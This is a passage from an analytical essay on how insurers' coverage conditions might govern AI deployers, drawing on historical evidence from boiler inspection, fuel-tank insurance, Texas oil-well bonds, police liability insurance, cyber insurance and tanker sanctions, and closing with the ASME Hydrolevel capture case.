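No court seems to have decided yet whether a deployer met an AI coverage condition. Lyons, writing in December 2026, still describes the fights over AI exclusions as "coming", and those would mostly be about what an exclusion means. Insurers could already be refusing claims without the public knowing. The refusal of Hamilton's claim became public because staff had to explain it to elected councillors, which a marketing agency would not have to do.

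Insurers are gathering more material that could be used in such disputes. Zorz (2026) reports in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* that underwriters now ask for records of bias testing and written procedures on human review. David Halbreich, a lawyer at Reed Smith who helps policyholders recover money from insurers, warns in the same interview that what a company discloses about its AI governance can become a warranty, which the insurer may use to deny a claim. A company that writes "a person reviews every decision" to impress an underwriter may therefore be held to that statement.

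An application answer about AI could also affect more than one policy, because AI losses are spread across several. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM repeated in September 2026 that losses are spread this way, without saying which policy would pay for which loss. In a dispute that doesn't involve AI, the insurer Great American is suing to rescind seven policies linked to a California landlord, and a single application answer could undo all of them, according to *Great American sues to rescind seven policies tied to California landlord* (Romero, 2026).

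### How insurers and vendors check compliance

A questionnaire is the cheapest check, but the hospitals could tick every box on Cottage's form without anyone inspecting their servers. Columbia relied on the answers to set the premium, then investigated them after the breach. ICS's answer may have been the kind of incomplete "yes" that Schwarcz and Wolff warn about. An AI deployer might likewise say that it filters output when the filter runs on only one of its five chatbots.

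Underwriters may also be too ready to believe their customers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a different survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so the gap suggests that underwriters are overconfident but doesn't prove it.

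An audit lets a knowledgeable outsider examine the system, but someone still has to act on the findings. Hamilton had a cybersecurity audit in 2021, three years before the attack. The Hamilton Independent reported that the city's auditor general later found staff had not carried out most of the recommendations because of a lack of resources, changes of leadership and weak institutional support. Nobody charged the city more or withdrew anything for this. An insurer's audit could be different, because the insurer can raise the premium the same month.

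Vendors and cloud hosts can monitor some conditions directly. A host can tell which filter is on and which model version is running. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with model providers to monitor policyholders' safeguards. But a host can't see whether a person read the output before it went out, or what the deployer does with a model it runs elsewhere.

Monitoring also weakens an insurer's threat to refuse a claim. Courts may hold that an insurer that knew of a breach and kept collecting premiums has given up its right to object. An insurer that can see the agency's filter setting every day therefore can't safely ignore a breach for two years and then refuse to pay. It has to warn the agency, charge it more or cancel the policy. That would be good for the agency and for music publishers, but an insurer that prefers to keep its right to refuse claims has a reason not to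 monitor.

#### What a log can prove

A deployer keeps logs and test reports as evidence for itself. Microsoft, for example, makes customers prove compliance when they ask for a defence. Suppose the music publisher complains in October about lyrics that the agency's assistant wrote in June. A good log would show the request, the reply, the model version and the filter setting at the time, and it could show whether the copying came from the model or from a copywriter who pasted the lyrics in later. Trout and colleagues say that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a deployer's setup mistake.

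A log is weaker evidence if its owner could have changed it. To guard against this, each entry can contain a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, and the deployer can send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day. If an employee altered a June entry in October, the fingerprints would no longer match, and the outsider's copy would expose the change. Fingerprints can't reveal an event that the software never recorded, so if the agency's staff sometimes used a personal chatbot account, the log would be accurate but incomplete.

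A log also can't show how carefully someone did their job, or what would have happened if the agency had used a different setting. An entry recording that a reviewer approved an advertisement at 14:02 proves only that somebody clicked a button. To find out whether a blocking filter would have caught the lyrics, an investigator would have to run the text through the June version of the filter, which the vendor may have replaced.

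Test reports can miss rare failures. In an earlier example, a writing assistant produced a million passages a year, of which 100 matched protected text. If the agency tested 200 typical passages, it would have about a 98% chance of finding no match. It would need to test roughly 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Red teaming needs fewer attempts because testers try to provoke copying, but a short report with no matches is still weak evidence that a rare failure won't occur.

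Claims can also arrive long after the event. In the United States, a copyright owner generally has three years to sue, and sometimes longer, so an agency that deletes its logs after 90 days may be unable to prove that it ran the required filter.

### A deterrence calculation

This example uses invented numbers and continues the case of the marketing agency, whose copyright filter costs $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 million claim from 3% to 1%. The agency has full cover on condition that the filter stays on.

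Suppose the insurer checks only after a claim. If the filter was off, the insurer discovers this in one claim out of four, and its refusal to pay holds up in 80% of those cases. The agency then has a 25% × 80% = 20% chance of losing its payout, as in the original filter example. Leaving the filter off costs the agency an average of $12,000 a year (3% × 20% × $2 million), which is $8,000 less than running it.

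The insurer could investigate claims more thoroughly, and it could also act before any claim is made. Suppose it inspects one customer in four each year, always notices a disabled filter, and charges $25,000 extra when it finds one. This adds an average of $6,250 a year to what a customer loses by disabling the filter. Suppose the insurer also takes $4,000 off the premium of any customer that lets it check the filter setting remotely.

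| What the insurer does | Yearly cost of leaving the filter off, if the agency could pay $2 million | The same, if the agency would go bankrupt after losing $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only after a claim | $12,000 | $3,000 |
| Adds the inspections | $18,250 | $9,250 |
| Adds the discount | $22,250 | $13,250 |
| Also makes refusal certain after a breach | $70,250 | $25,250 |

The inspections and the discount together are enough for the richer agency, but the poorer agency needs everything in the table. Even if the insurer were certain to refuse its claims, the poorer agency would lose only the $15,000 a year that it would lose uninsured, so the threat of a refused claim alone never outweighs the cost of the filter.

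The extra measures could save the insurer more than they cost. Its average payout per agency, after allowing for refusals, is $48,000 a year with the filter off and $20,000 with it on. Suppose it insures 100 agencies of the richer kind, half of which already ran the filter, and an inspection costs $3,000. The inspections and discounts would cost it $475,000 a year, and it would save $1.4 million a year if the other 50 agencies switched their filters on. The discount has to depend on a confirmed setting, because many agencies would take the $4,000 and leave the filter off if they only had to tick a box.

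Poor records reduce the incentive too. Suppose the insurer also refuses one claim in five from agencies that ran the filter but can't prove it. Such an agency would lose an average of $4,000 a year despite complying, so the threat of refusal would give it an incentive of only $8,000 to run the filter, instead of $12,000.

The chance of discovering a broken condition probably varies a great deal between kinds of loss. After a ransomware attack, investigators look for how the attackers got in, so they are likely to notice a missing login step. A copyright complaint gives an insurer less reason to examine an agency's settings. A vendor that makes the customer prove compliance avoids this problem, because a customer with the filter off cannot honestly prove it.

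The calculation also assumes that whoever decides about the filter knows the condition and bears the loss. In Hamilton, staff knew that the city did not comply, councillors said they did not know, and taxpayers paid. A letter from the insurer to the council in 2023 might have made more difference there than a larger penalty.

### When the injured person goes unpaid

The main objection to refusing claims is that it can hurt people who did nothing wrong. If the kitchenware shop stopped testing its chatbot and its insurer refuses to pay, the customer burned by the exploding jar still has a claim against the shop. If the shop can't pay, she bears the loss because the shop broke a promise she never knew about. The order in the ICS case, which removed cover for "any person or entity", would have had this effect on any customer or supplier with a claim.

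The insurer could instead pay first and recover the money from the policyholder afterwards, as Columbia tried to do. In that case, the patients' settlement did not have to wait for the argument over Cottage's security. Paying first need not weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose the poorer marketing agency owes the music publisher $2 million and had its filter off. If the insurer refuses to pay, the agency's owners lose $500,000 and the publisher loses the other $1.5 million. If the insurer pays and then pursues the agency, the owners still lose $500,000, but the insurer loses the $1.5 million instead of the publisher. The insurer would raise its premiums to allow for this, but it would also have a much stronger reason to check the filter before anything went wrong.

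Columbia could choose whether to pay, and an insurer that doesn't expect to recover the money usually won't pay voluntarily. Where insurance is compulsory, the law sometimes requires the insurer to pay. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, a motor insurer can't refuse to pay an injured person because the car's condition breached the policy, though it may recover the money from the policyholder. The law does not require a shop to insure its chatbot, so no comparable rule protects the burned customer.

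Legislatures could also make the penalty proportional to the breach. Under the British rules, an insurer that would have charged a higher premium pays a reduced share of the claim, and a lapse that could not have contributed to the loss does not reduce the payout. Both rules leave more money for injured people, but they also make it cheaper to break a condition. If the marketing agency lost only 40% of its payout, the $12,000 in the first row of the table would fall to $4,800, and the insurer would have to use inspections to make up for the weaker deterrent.

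Inspections and surcharges avoid much of the problem because they penalise a deployer before it has injured anyone. But if the insurer cancels the shop's policy in March because nobody tests the chatbot, and the shop keeps the chatbot running, the customer who is burned in April has no insurer to claim from. A higher premium with a deadline for starting the tests would keep her protected in the meantime.

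## How coverage terms worked in earlier industries

A deadline for testing the kitchenware shop's chatbot protects customers only if the shop meets it and the tests catch dangerous advice. No study yet seems to have measured whether AI coverage terms reduce harm. But insurers set terms for boilers, wiring, fuel tanks, oil wells, police forces, computer networks and oil tankers long before they insured chatbots, and researchers have measured the results in a few of these industries.

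### Boilers, wiring and fire

Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century. In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat, blew up, and more than 1,000 people died. The next year a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which insured a boiler only after its own inspector had examined it. Inspectors returned during the policy and could tell the owner to repair the boiler or run it at a lower pressure. An owner who refused could lose coverage. For much of its history the company spent more on inspections than on claims. Microsoft, by contrast, asks for proof of safeguards only after a customer has been sued.

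Coverage terms could not stop an owner from running a dangerous boiler without insurance. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and two years later the state passed a law that led to detailed boiler rules. In 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers finished a model code that most states eventually adopted. Many states let insurers' staff carry out legally required inspections, so an owner who ignores an inspector can lose the right to run the boiler as well as the policy.

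In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, asked his fire insurer for a lower premium because he had made the mill safer. The insurer refused, so Allen and other mill owners set up a mutual insurer for mills with good fire protection. The factory mutuals later inspected members' mills and pressed the owners to install sprinklers.

Electric lighting created a new fire risk that insurers knew little about. William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected wiring for insurers at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, opened a testing laboratory there in 1894 that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It tested products such as switches and lamps against written standards and listed those that passed. In 1896 a group made up mostly of insurers' representatives founded the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), partly because installers around Boston faced nine different sets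 of rules for sprinkler pipes. The National Electrical Code dates from 1897, and the NFPA has published it since 1911. State and local governments across the United States have written it into law. Manufacturers and trades have at times tried to shape such codes in their own favour.

A builder who ignored the code risked a higher premium or being refused coverage. Once a town adopted the code, a local inspector could also refuse to approve the building.

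Boiler explosions and electrical fires became much rarer over the twentieth century, but it is hard to say how much insurers contributed. Over the same period, manufacturers switched to better steel and welding, factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, cities built water mains and paid for fire brigades, and states passed the boiler laws.

Comparing insured boilers with uninsured ones can't show whether insurers prevented explosions, because insurers choose which boilers to cover. Suppose a state has 9,000 sound boilers, of which 0.1% explode each year, and 1,000 cracked ones, of which 2% do. If an insurer accepts only the sound ones, its boilers explode one-twentieth as often as the rest, even though it has prevented none of the state's 29 explosions a year. Now suppose the insurer's inspectors persuade the owners of 500 cracked boilers to repair them, and the insurer then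 covers those boilers too. Explosions fall by about a third, to between 19 and 20 a year, but insured boilers still explode one-twentieth as often as uninsured ones.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

A study of underground fuel tanks avoids much of this problem because tank owners had to have coverage. Most of the tanks are at gas stations. Old ones are usually bare steel, which rusts until gasoline leaks into the soil and sometimes into drinking water. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required owners to have at least $1 million of coverage per leak, either from a private insurer or from a state fund. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states set up funds.

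*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan with Illinois and Indiana, all of which set up nearly identical funds in 1988 or 1989. Owners typically paid $100 a year per tank, whether new or 30 years old, and a motor fuel tax covered most of the rest. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1, 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

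The private insurers based premiums on risk. At one large insurer, a new single-walled tank cost at least $284 a year to insure, and one more than 35 years old cost $1,850. The equivalent premiums for double-walled tanks were $185 and $620. For a station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks, replacing them a year early would have cost the owner about $2,700, mostly in financing, and saved about $3,300 in premiums. Under a state fund, the owner would have saved nothing on premiums.

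| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to fit leak detectors by 1993 and protect old tanks against rust by 1998. Yin and colleagues therefore subtract the fall in Illinois from the fall in Michigan, which leaves a drop of about 1.5 leaks a year per 100 sites, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years that comes to about 3,200 leaks avoided. Cleaning them up would have cost about $400 million, at an average of $125,000 each.

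The estimated effect depends on whether the two states' declines are compared in absolute or percentage terms. Michigan started with more leaks, so the same percentage decline would remove more leaks there than in Illinois. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. The actual rate was 2.56, so the switch to private insurance prevented about 0.95 leaks per 100 sites by this measure. That is roughly 250 leaks a year, instead of the 400 estimated from absolute declines, and is still a large benefit, worth about $250 million over the eight years.

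About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, which removed or replaced more of their old tanks. The other half came from closures, because the stations Michigan lost had been leakier, though it did not lose more of them than its neighbours.

#### Could something else explain it?

Yin and colleagues think private insurance was unlikely to make owners hide leaks, even though the insurer quoted above raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. Owners who failed to report a leak faced a fine of $11,000 a day, and an insurer could cancel an owner's policy for lying about past leaks. A hidden leak would also make a station hard to sell, since buyers normally test the soil first.

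A more serious weakness is that only one state changed its system. The study's margins of error account for mistakes in the records, but not for the possibility that Michigan would have diverged from its neighbours anyway. Michigan's tanks were older, with a median age of 14 years in 1990 compared with 11 in Illinois, so the federal deadlines may have forced more replacements there. Yin and colleagues suggested repeating the study in the nine other states that had since closed their funds.

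#### What the tank study tested

Owners in all three states had full cover before and after 1995. The study therefore compares risk-priced insurance with flat-fee insurance, and it can't show whether insured stations were safer than they would have been without insurance. The Michigan results would fit both versions of the earlier example of 100 marketing agencies, including the one in which having no insurance led to the least harm.

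Insurers of fuel tanks relied mainly on price, although conditions played a part. One insurer refused to cover a typical 1975 system with bare steel tanks and no rust protection, while two others offered to cover it for $3,800 and $5,610 a year. Insurers often turned down tanks that failed the EPA's new technical standards, years before those standards applied to old tanks. This may explain why Illinois abruptly lost many stations in 1999, just after the last deadline, while Michigan, where most substandard stations had already closed or upgraded, did not.

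The state funds also set conditions, requiring owners to meet the federal technical standards and report a suspected leak within a day. William Foskett, an EPA official, told the researchers that funds with the power to limit payment to owners who broke the rules did not necessarily use it. Owners and legislators regarded payment as an entitlement, and a refusal would have left petrol in the ground. The case of the customer burned by the exploding jar raised the same difficulty. The private insurers mostly avoided it by charging more before a leak, so they rarely had to choose between paying a careless owner and leaving the pollution in place.

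### Oil wells in Texas

Michigan's stations already had to have cover, but many small oil companies in Texas had little or none until the state required it. A company that stops producing is supposed to plug its wells with cement so that oil and salt water can't leak into the groundwater. If it goes bankrupt first, the state inherits an "orphan" well. A company with few assets therefore had little reason to set money aside for plugging, much like the marketing agency that would go bankrupt after losing $500,000.

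A 2001 Texas law required every oil and gas company to provide financial security, usually a bond. A company without security could not renew its annual licence. With a surety bond, an insurer promises to pay the state if the company doesn't meet its obligations, and can then try to recover the money from the company. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's short account of the research, reports that insurers charged more, or refused to issue a bond, when a company looked unable to pay for its environmental costs or had a poor safety record.

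Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the timing of those renewals to measure the law's effects. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, assigns each company a renewal month. The rule therefore took effect for one group of companies at a time between March 2002 and February 2003, and no company could choose its date. Boomhower could compare the output of companies that already needed a bond with that of similar companies that would need one a few months later. He also used Louisiana, which made no such change, to check that a national event such as a fall in the oil price had not caused the effects he measured.

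Small companies left the industry in large numbers. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that 9.2% of companies left in the year before the rule, 14.9% in the year it took effect and 5.5% in the year after. In the year the rule took effect, 28.3% of the smallest fifth left, compared with 7.1% of the largest fifth. Many of the smallest had annual revenue below about $27,000. Small companies that stayed cut their output by about 5% and transferred more of their oil fields to other operators.

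The environmental results improved sharply:

| Outcome | Change after the rule |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells left by companies that quit, per oil field lease | Down 65% |
| All orphan wells left each month | From about 16 to about 3 |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | Down 25% |
| Blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

The figures on orphan wells are the most convincing, because the drop came as soon as the companies that were leaving had bonds. The fall in violations also fits the explanation, since small companies accounted for it and large ones barely changed. The figures on blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) are less convincing, because Boomhower had only statewide counts that he could not reliably match to companies. If the rule mainly affected small operators, the total could drop by half or more only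 if they had caused most of the blowouts.

Trout cites the study as evidence that compulsory insurance can correct the behaviour of companies that could not pay for the damage they cause. The study supports that claim but provides less evidence about the effects of coaching and inspections by insurers. Much of the improvement came from the worst companies leaving and larger ones with better records taking over their production, so the bond worked mostly by screening out companies. An equivalent rule for AI might lead many small firms to drop their chatbots instead of improving them, which would reduce both the harm and the benefits.

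The rule did not end the problem of orphan wells. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* explains that the size of the bond depends on the number of wells. Under the commission's rules, a company with 100 or more wells could cover them all for $250,000. For a company with 500 wells, that is $500 per well, a small fraction of the cost of plugging one. The article describes how bankruptcies during the pandemic led to another wave of abandoned wells, and Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow, contaminating land and water* reports that the number of orphaned wells is still rising.

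Liabilities can also pass to companies less able to cover them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that the least valuable wells were especially likely to pass to low-value companies, and that wells were less likely to be plugged after they changed hands. Compulsory insurance for AI deployers would face a similar risk if a company could move its most dangerous chatbot to a subsidiary with few assets and the minimum cover.

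### Police departments

Police insurance comes closer to what AI insurers propose, because insurers tell departments how to behave. Most American towns buy insurance for claims against their officers, often including claims of assault and discrimination. John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago, interviewed 29 people in the industry for research he describes in *An Insurance-Based Typology of Police Misconduct* (2016).

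Insurers of police departments write model policies, including one on how to conduct a lawful strip search, and pay for training on simulators. They review documents and ride along with officers. Rappaport's post for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police*, mentions an insurer that sent staff incognito to bars where officers drank, to listen to the gossip. Some insurers press a town to dismiss an officer who attracts too many claims. They enforce their demands through premiums and the threat to withdraw cover, and towns have closed their police departments after losing it. Priceonomics reported that the department in Sorrento, Louisiana, lost its cover after it "basically ignored underwriting regulations", in the words of the insurer's manager.

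The best-documented example is St. Ann, a suburb of St. Louis. Its officers' car chases had led to 19 crashes and 11 injuries in two years, and in 2017 a driver fleeing a police stop for an expired licence plate left another motorist permanently disabled. The town's risk pool, a fund through which local governments insure one another, threatened to cancel its cover unless it restricted chases. Other cover would have cost nearly twice as much, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's summary of a Washington Post report. In 2019 the department banned high-speed chases for traffic offences and minor non-violent crimes.

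"I didn't really have a choice," the police chief said. He expected that higher premiums would have cost him ten officers.

The condition was specific, the department knew about it, and breaking it would have cost more than complying. It remained a term of one town's coverage and did not become law. Accounts of the case include no figure for crashes after 2019, so even this case shows a clear change in policy but no measured effect on injuries.

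#### The Vallejo study

Few researchers have tried to measure how insurance affects police behaviour. Clark (2026), in *Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight*, studied Vallejo, California, which had belonged for decades to a pool that based members' charges mainly on payroll. Claims against Vallejo's police were so costly that in late 2017 the pool voted to raise the amount the city paid on its own claims from $500,000 to $2.5 million. Vallejo left in July 2018 and joined another organisation, which bought insurance for it on the market. The city's annual contribution rose from about $392,000 to $853,000 in the first year and passed $2.4 million by 2023–24. It also had to pay the first $2 million itself.

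Clark measured how many violent crimes the police cleared, which generally means they made an arrest and passed the case on for prosecution. He used data from 893 other California agencies to estimate how many Vallejo would have cleared without the change in insurance. From about the eighth month, Vallejo cleared roughly 30 more violent crimes a month than this estimate. Its average before the switch was about 34 a month. He repeated the analysis on 248 agencies that had not changed their insurance, and only one showed a larger effect.

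The result is impressive for a single city, but it doesn't measure misconduct. Clark says comparable monthly data on misconduct are difficult or impossible to get. He reports that complaints from outside the department fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019, while investigations the department started itself rose from 6 to 12. Two years of small numbers can't show a trend, and people may also stop complaining when they expect nothing to come of it.

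It is also unclear what part the insurer played. Vallejo got a new insurer, a much higher premium and a new risk manager at the same time as its share of a claim rose from $500,000 to $2 million, so in that sense it had less insurance than before. Any improvement could have come from the city's own exposure to losses instead of an insurer's advice, as skeptics of regulation by insurance would expect.

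#### Which misconduct insurers notice

Rappaport sorts police misconduct by how much a claim is worth and how long it takes to arrive. A shooting leads to an expensive claim soon afterwards, so an insurer has good reason to act and can see whether its advice is working. Wrongful convictions also lead to expensive claims, but these arrive much later, because people who are exonerated have spent more than 13 years in prison on average. As far as he could tell, insurers did not charge more to departments that failed to record interrogations, even though recording helps to prevent false confessions. Damages for unlawful street stops are too small for insurers to care much about.

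The same distinction is useful for AI. A chatbot that causes a burn resembles the shooting, because the injury is obvious and the customer can sue at once. A hiring tool that turns away older applicants may be more like a wrongful conviction, since applicants may not learn for years why they heard nothing. Bad advice that costs thousands of people $20 each is like the unlawful stop.

Small towns pay premiums too low to cover the cost of inspections, and they have too few claims for an insurer to tell a careful department from a lucky one. Some have policies that pay every claim from the first dollar, so they bear no direct share of the loss. The largest cities usually have no outside insurer, so, like technology companies that pay their own claims, they have no insurer's conditions to meet.

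### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest of these cases to AI insurance, and the one whose record Trout disagrees about with Schwarcz and Wolff. After the ransomware losses of 2019 and 2020, insurers became stricter about security, especially multi-factor authentication. By 2022, both Travelers and Hamilton's insurer were asking about it.

The timing suggests insurers helped spread multi-factor authentication, at least among companies that wanted to keep their cover. But New York's financial regulator had already required it for many financial firms in rules from 2017, and in May 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to adopt it. Ransomware itself also gave every company a reason to improve its logins. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to follow similar companies that did and did not need to renew a cyber policy in those years, as Boomhower did with licence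 renewals.

Weak checks also make it harder to learn whether a safeguard works. Suppose using multi-factor authentication on every account cuts a customer's yearly chance of an attack from 5% to 2%, and using it on only some accounts does nothing. Of 100 customers, 60 use it on every account, 30 use it on some, and 10 don't use it, but all 90 that use it tick "yes" on the form. The insurer will see attacks on 3% of the customers that said yes and 5% of those that said no. It will conclude that the safeguard prevents 40% of attacks when it prevents 60%, and it may give too small a discount or drop the requirement.

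An AI insurer that relies on a form would make this mistake. A vendor that can see each customer's filter setting would avoid it, because it could compare copying claims from customers who had the filter on with claims from those who had it off.

On harm, the record is thin. Nobody seems to have shown how many attacks the insurers' requirements prevented.

### Tankers and Iranian oil

In 2012 governments used insurance to control access to trade. Shipowners normally buy cover for oil spills and other liabilities from mutual insurers called protection and indemnity clubs. About a dozen clubs, many of them in Europe, covered more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. International treaties require large tankers to prove they have pollution cover, so those without it can't enter most major ports.

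The European Union banned insurers under its jurisdiction from covering ships that carried Iranian oil, with full effect from July 1, 2012. The clubs enforced the ban on their members, and a shipowner that ignored it risked having no cover for a spill that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule was unrelated to how safely ships were operated, and it began as public law, unlike the boiler and electrical codes, which insurers and engineers developed before legislatures adopted them.

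Iran's oil exports fell by roughly 40% in 2012, from about 2.5 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The insurance ban was not the only cause. In the same year, the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that helped pay for it. But the reaction of Iran's customers shows that the insurance ban mattered. Japan passed a law under which the government would guarantee up to $7.6 billion for a tanker, and South Korean refiners stopped importing Iranian oil until Iran began delivering it in its own ships.

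These responses also show how an insurance requirement can be bypassed. A government can replace the missing insurance, and a seller can use its own ships with weaker cover. This happened on a larger scale after December 2022, when the G7 countries, the EU and Australia allowed their insurers to cover Russian crude shipments only if the oil sold for $60 a barrel or less. Traders had to supply statements about the price, and the insurers mostly had to rely on them. Russia assembled a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers, many with insurers whose reliability nobody could confirm. A spill from one of those ships would leave people on the polluted coast worse off than if the tanker had kept its ordinary cover.

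Vendors and insurers have less control over AI deployers than the insurance clubs had over tanker owners. A deployer doesn't need proof of insurance to put a chatbot on its website, and if it finds a vendor's terms too strict, it can download a model and run it without an indemnity.

### How the cases score

The table rates each case on the five tests for a coverage condition. The ratings are judgements based on the histories above. "Priced" means that the term was mainly a price, and a careless customer could pay more instead of complying.

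| Case | Specific | Known in advance | Checked before a loss | Breach costs more | Cover needed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once in law | Partly, until in law | None that isolates insurers |
| Fire and wiring codes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once in law | Largely | None that isolates insurers |
| State tank funds | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Yes, by law | Used as the comparison |
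| Private tank insurance | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Priced | Yes, by law | Leaks cut by 15% to 23% of the starting rate |
| Texas oil bonds | Yes | Yes | Yes, at renewal | Yes | Yes, by law | Orphan wells down 65%, violations down 25% |
| Police | Often | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, if the insurer threatens to leave | Yes, except in the largest cities | None on misconduct |
| Cyber | Sometimes | Usually | Rarely at first | Uncertain | Partly | None on attacks |
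| Iranian oil | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Exports down about 40%, with other sanctions |

Fuel tanks and oil wells are the two cases with a measured fall in harm, and in both the law required coverage. Both also had accident records that did not depend on insurance claims, because Michigan's inspectors counted leaks and the Texas commission counted abandoned wells whether or not anyone sued.

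No general law requires a marketing agency or a kitchenware shop to insure its AI, and no public register records when these systems copy songs or give dangerous advice. Large customers may demand proof of insurance, but a shop that sells to the public has no such customers. In these respects, an AI deployer is more like a company that buys cyber insurance than like a gas station.

Most AI deployers, like most gas stations, are too small for an insurer to inspect closely. Insurers of gas station tanks therefore based premiums on a few facts that were easy to establish, such as the tank's age and whether it had a double wall. Some facts about an AI system are just as easy to establish, including whether its filter is set to block content, which model version is running and whether an agent can issue refunds above $50. An insurer that could confirm these through the vendor would not need to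 send anyone to the deployer's office.

The link between safeguards and harm is much weaker for AI than it was for storage tanks. Engineers knew that bare steel rusts and that leaks were concentrated in old tanks, but there is no comparable record of how much a blocking filter or a spending limit reduces claims. A chatbot can also change overnight when the vendor replaces its model, whereas a tank decays slowly. An insurer that set a discount for a safe model version in January might have no reason to give it in June.

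A few vendors supply most AI deployers, so testing one widely used model or filter could protect thousands of them, as UL's test of a lamp protected everyone who bought it. But a tested lamp can still start a fire if the buyer connects it to overloaded wiring, which is why the electrical code governs the installation as well as the product. A chatbot's safety similarly depends on the deployer's instructions, data and tools, and on the staff who are supposed to read the transcripts.

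## Who writes the conditions and whose interests they serve

Requiring a single filter or safety code can protect the customers of thousands of deployers, but whoever writes the requirement also gains power over rivals, customers and people outside the contract. Lawyers and economists call it capture when the people a rule binds, or those who profit from it, shape it at the public's expense. Vendors, competitors and insurers can capture a coverage condition, as can a firm that both writes the standard and sells the insurance.

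### Conditions that require the vendor's own tools

Microsoft alone decides which safeguards customers must use to stay covered by its copyright promise. For some safeguards it accepts the customer's own solution, and for others only a Microsoft tool.

| Safeguard | What the customer can use |
|---|---|
| System message against copying | Its own wording or Microsoft's sample |
| Test for copied output | Red teaming, systematic measurement or an "equivalent approach" |
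| Filter for protected text or code | Microsoft's filter only |
| Filter for jailbreaks | Microsoft's Prompt Shield only |
| Filter for GitHub's coding products | GitHub's own duplicate detection only |

If another company sold a filter that missed 5 of every 100 copied passages while Microsoft's missed 40, the marketing agency could protect music publishers better by switching, but it would lose its cover. To keep the cover and get the better protection, it would have to run both filters and put up with the harmless text that each blocks. Many agencies would not bother, and the rival would lose sales for reasons unrelated to quality.

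However, Microsoft has a good reason for this rule, because it pays for the copying that its filter misses and can't easily judge a filter that another company built. There is no evidence that Microsoft wrote the list to keep rivals out. It could remove that suspicion by accepting any filter that catches as much copying as its own on a published test. But it doesn't give a catch rate for its own filter, so nobody can show that another one is equivalent.

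Microsoft also revises the list without giving a vote to its customers or the publishers whose work the filter protects. This may do little harm on copyright, because Microsoft would have to pay more claims if it loosened the list. That financial incentive doesn't exist for harms the promise doesn't cover, such as defamation.

### The boiler code and a rival's product

Companies can also turn an independent body's code to their own advantage. By the early 1980s, 46 US states had adopted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The code requires heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades.

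The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how Hydrolevel came to compete with McDonnell & Miller. Hydrolevel sold a cutoff with a short time delay, so that bubbling water would not turn the boiler off needlessly. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, a longtime McDonnell & Miller customer, switched to Hydrolevel.

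John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who could reply without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the reply as "unofficial". His answer, sent on ASME's letterhead, warned that with a delay there was no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level.

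The reasoning was wrong, as an appeals court later pointed out, because a manufacturer could allow for the delay by mounting the device higher. If the water fell an inch a minute and the delay lasted 30 seconds, mounting it half an inch higher would be enough. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

Hardin worked for the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which had inspected boilers since the 1860s. Because Hartford paid for explosions, it had reason to welcome any device that prevented them. But the conglomerate ITT owned a controlling interest in Hartford, and it bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. The opinion doesn't establish why Hardin helped. Still, his part in the scheme weakens the argument that insurers will write honest standards because they pay the claims, since an insurer's staff and owners can have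 other interests.

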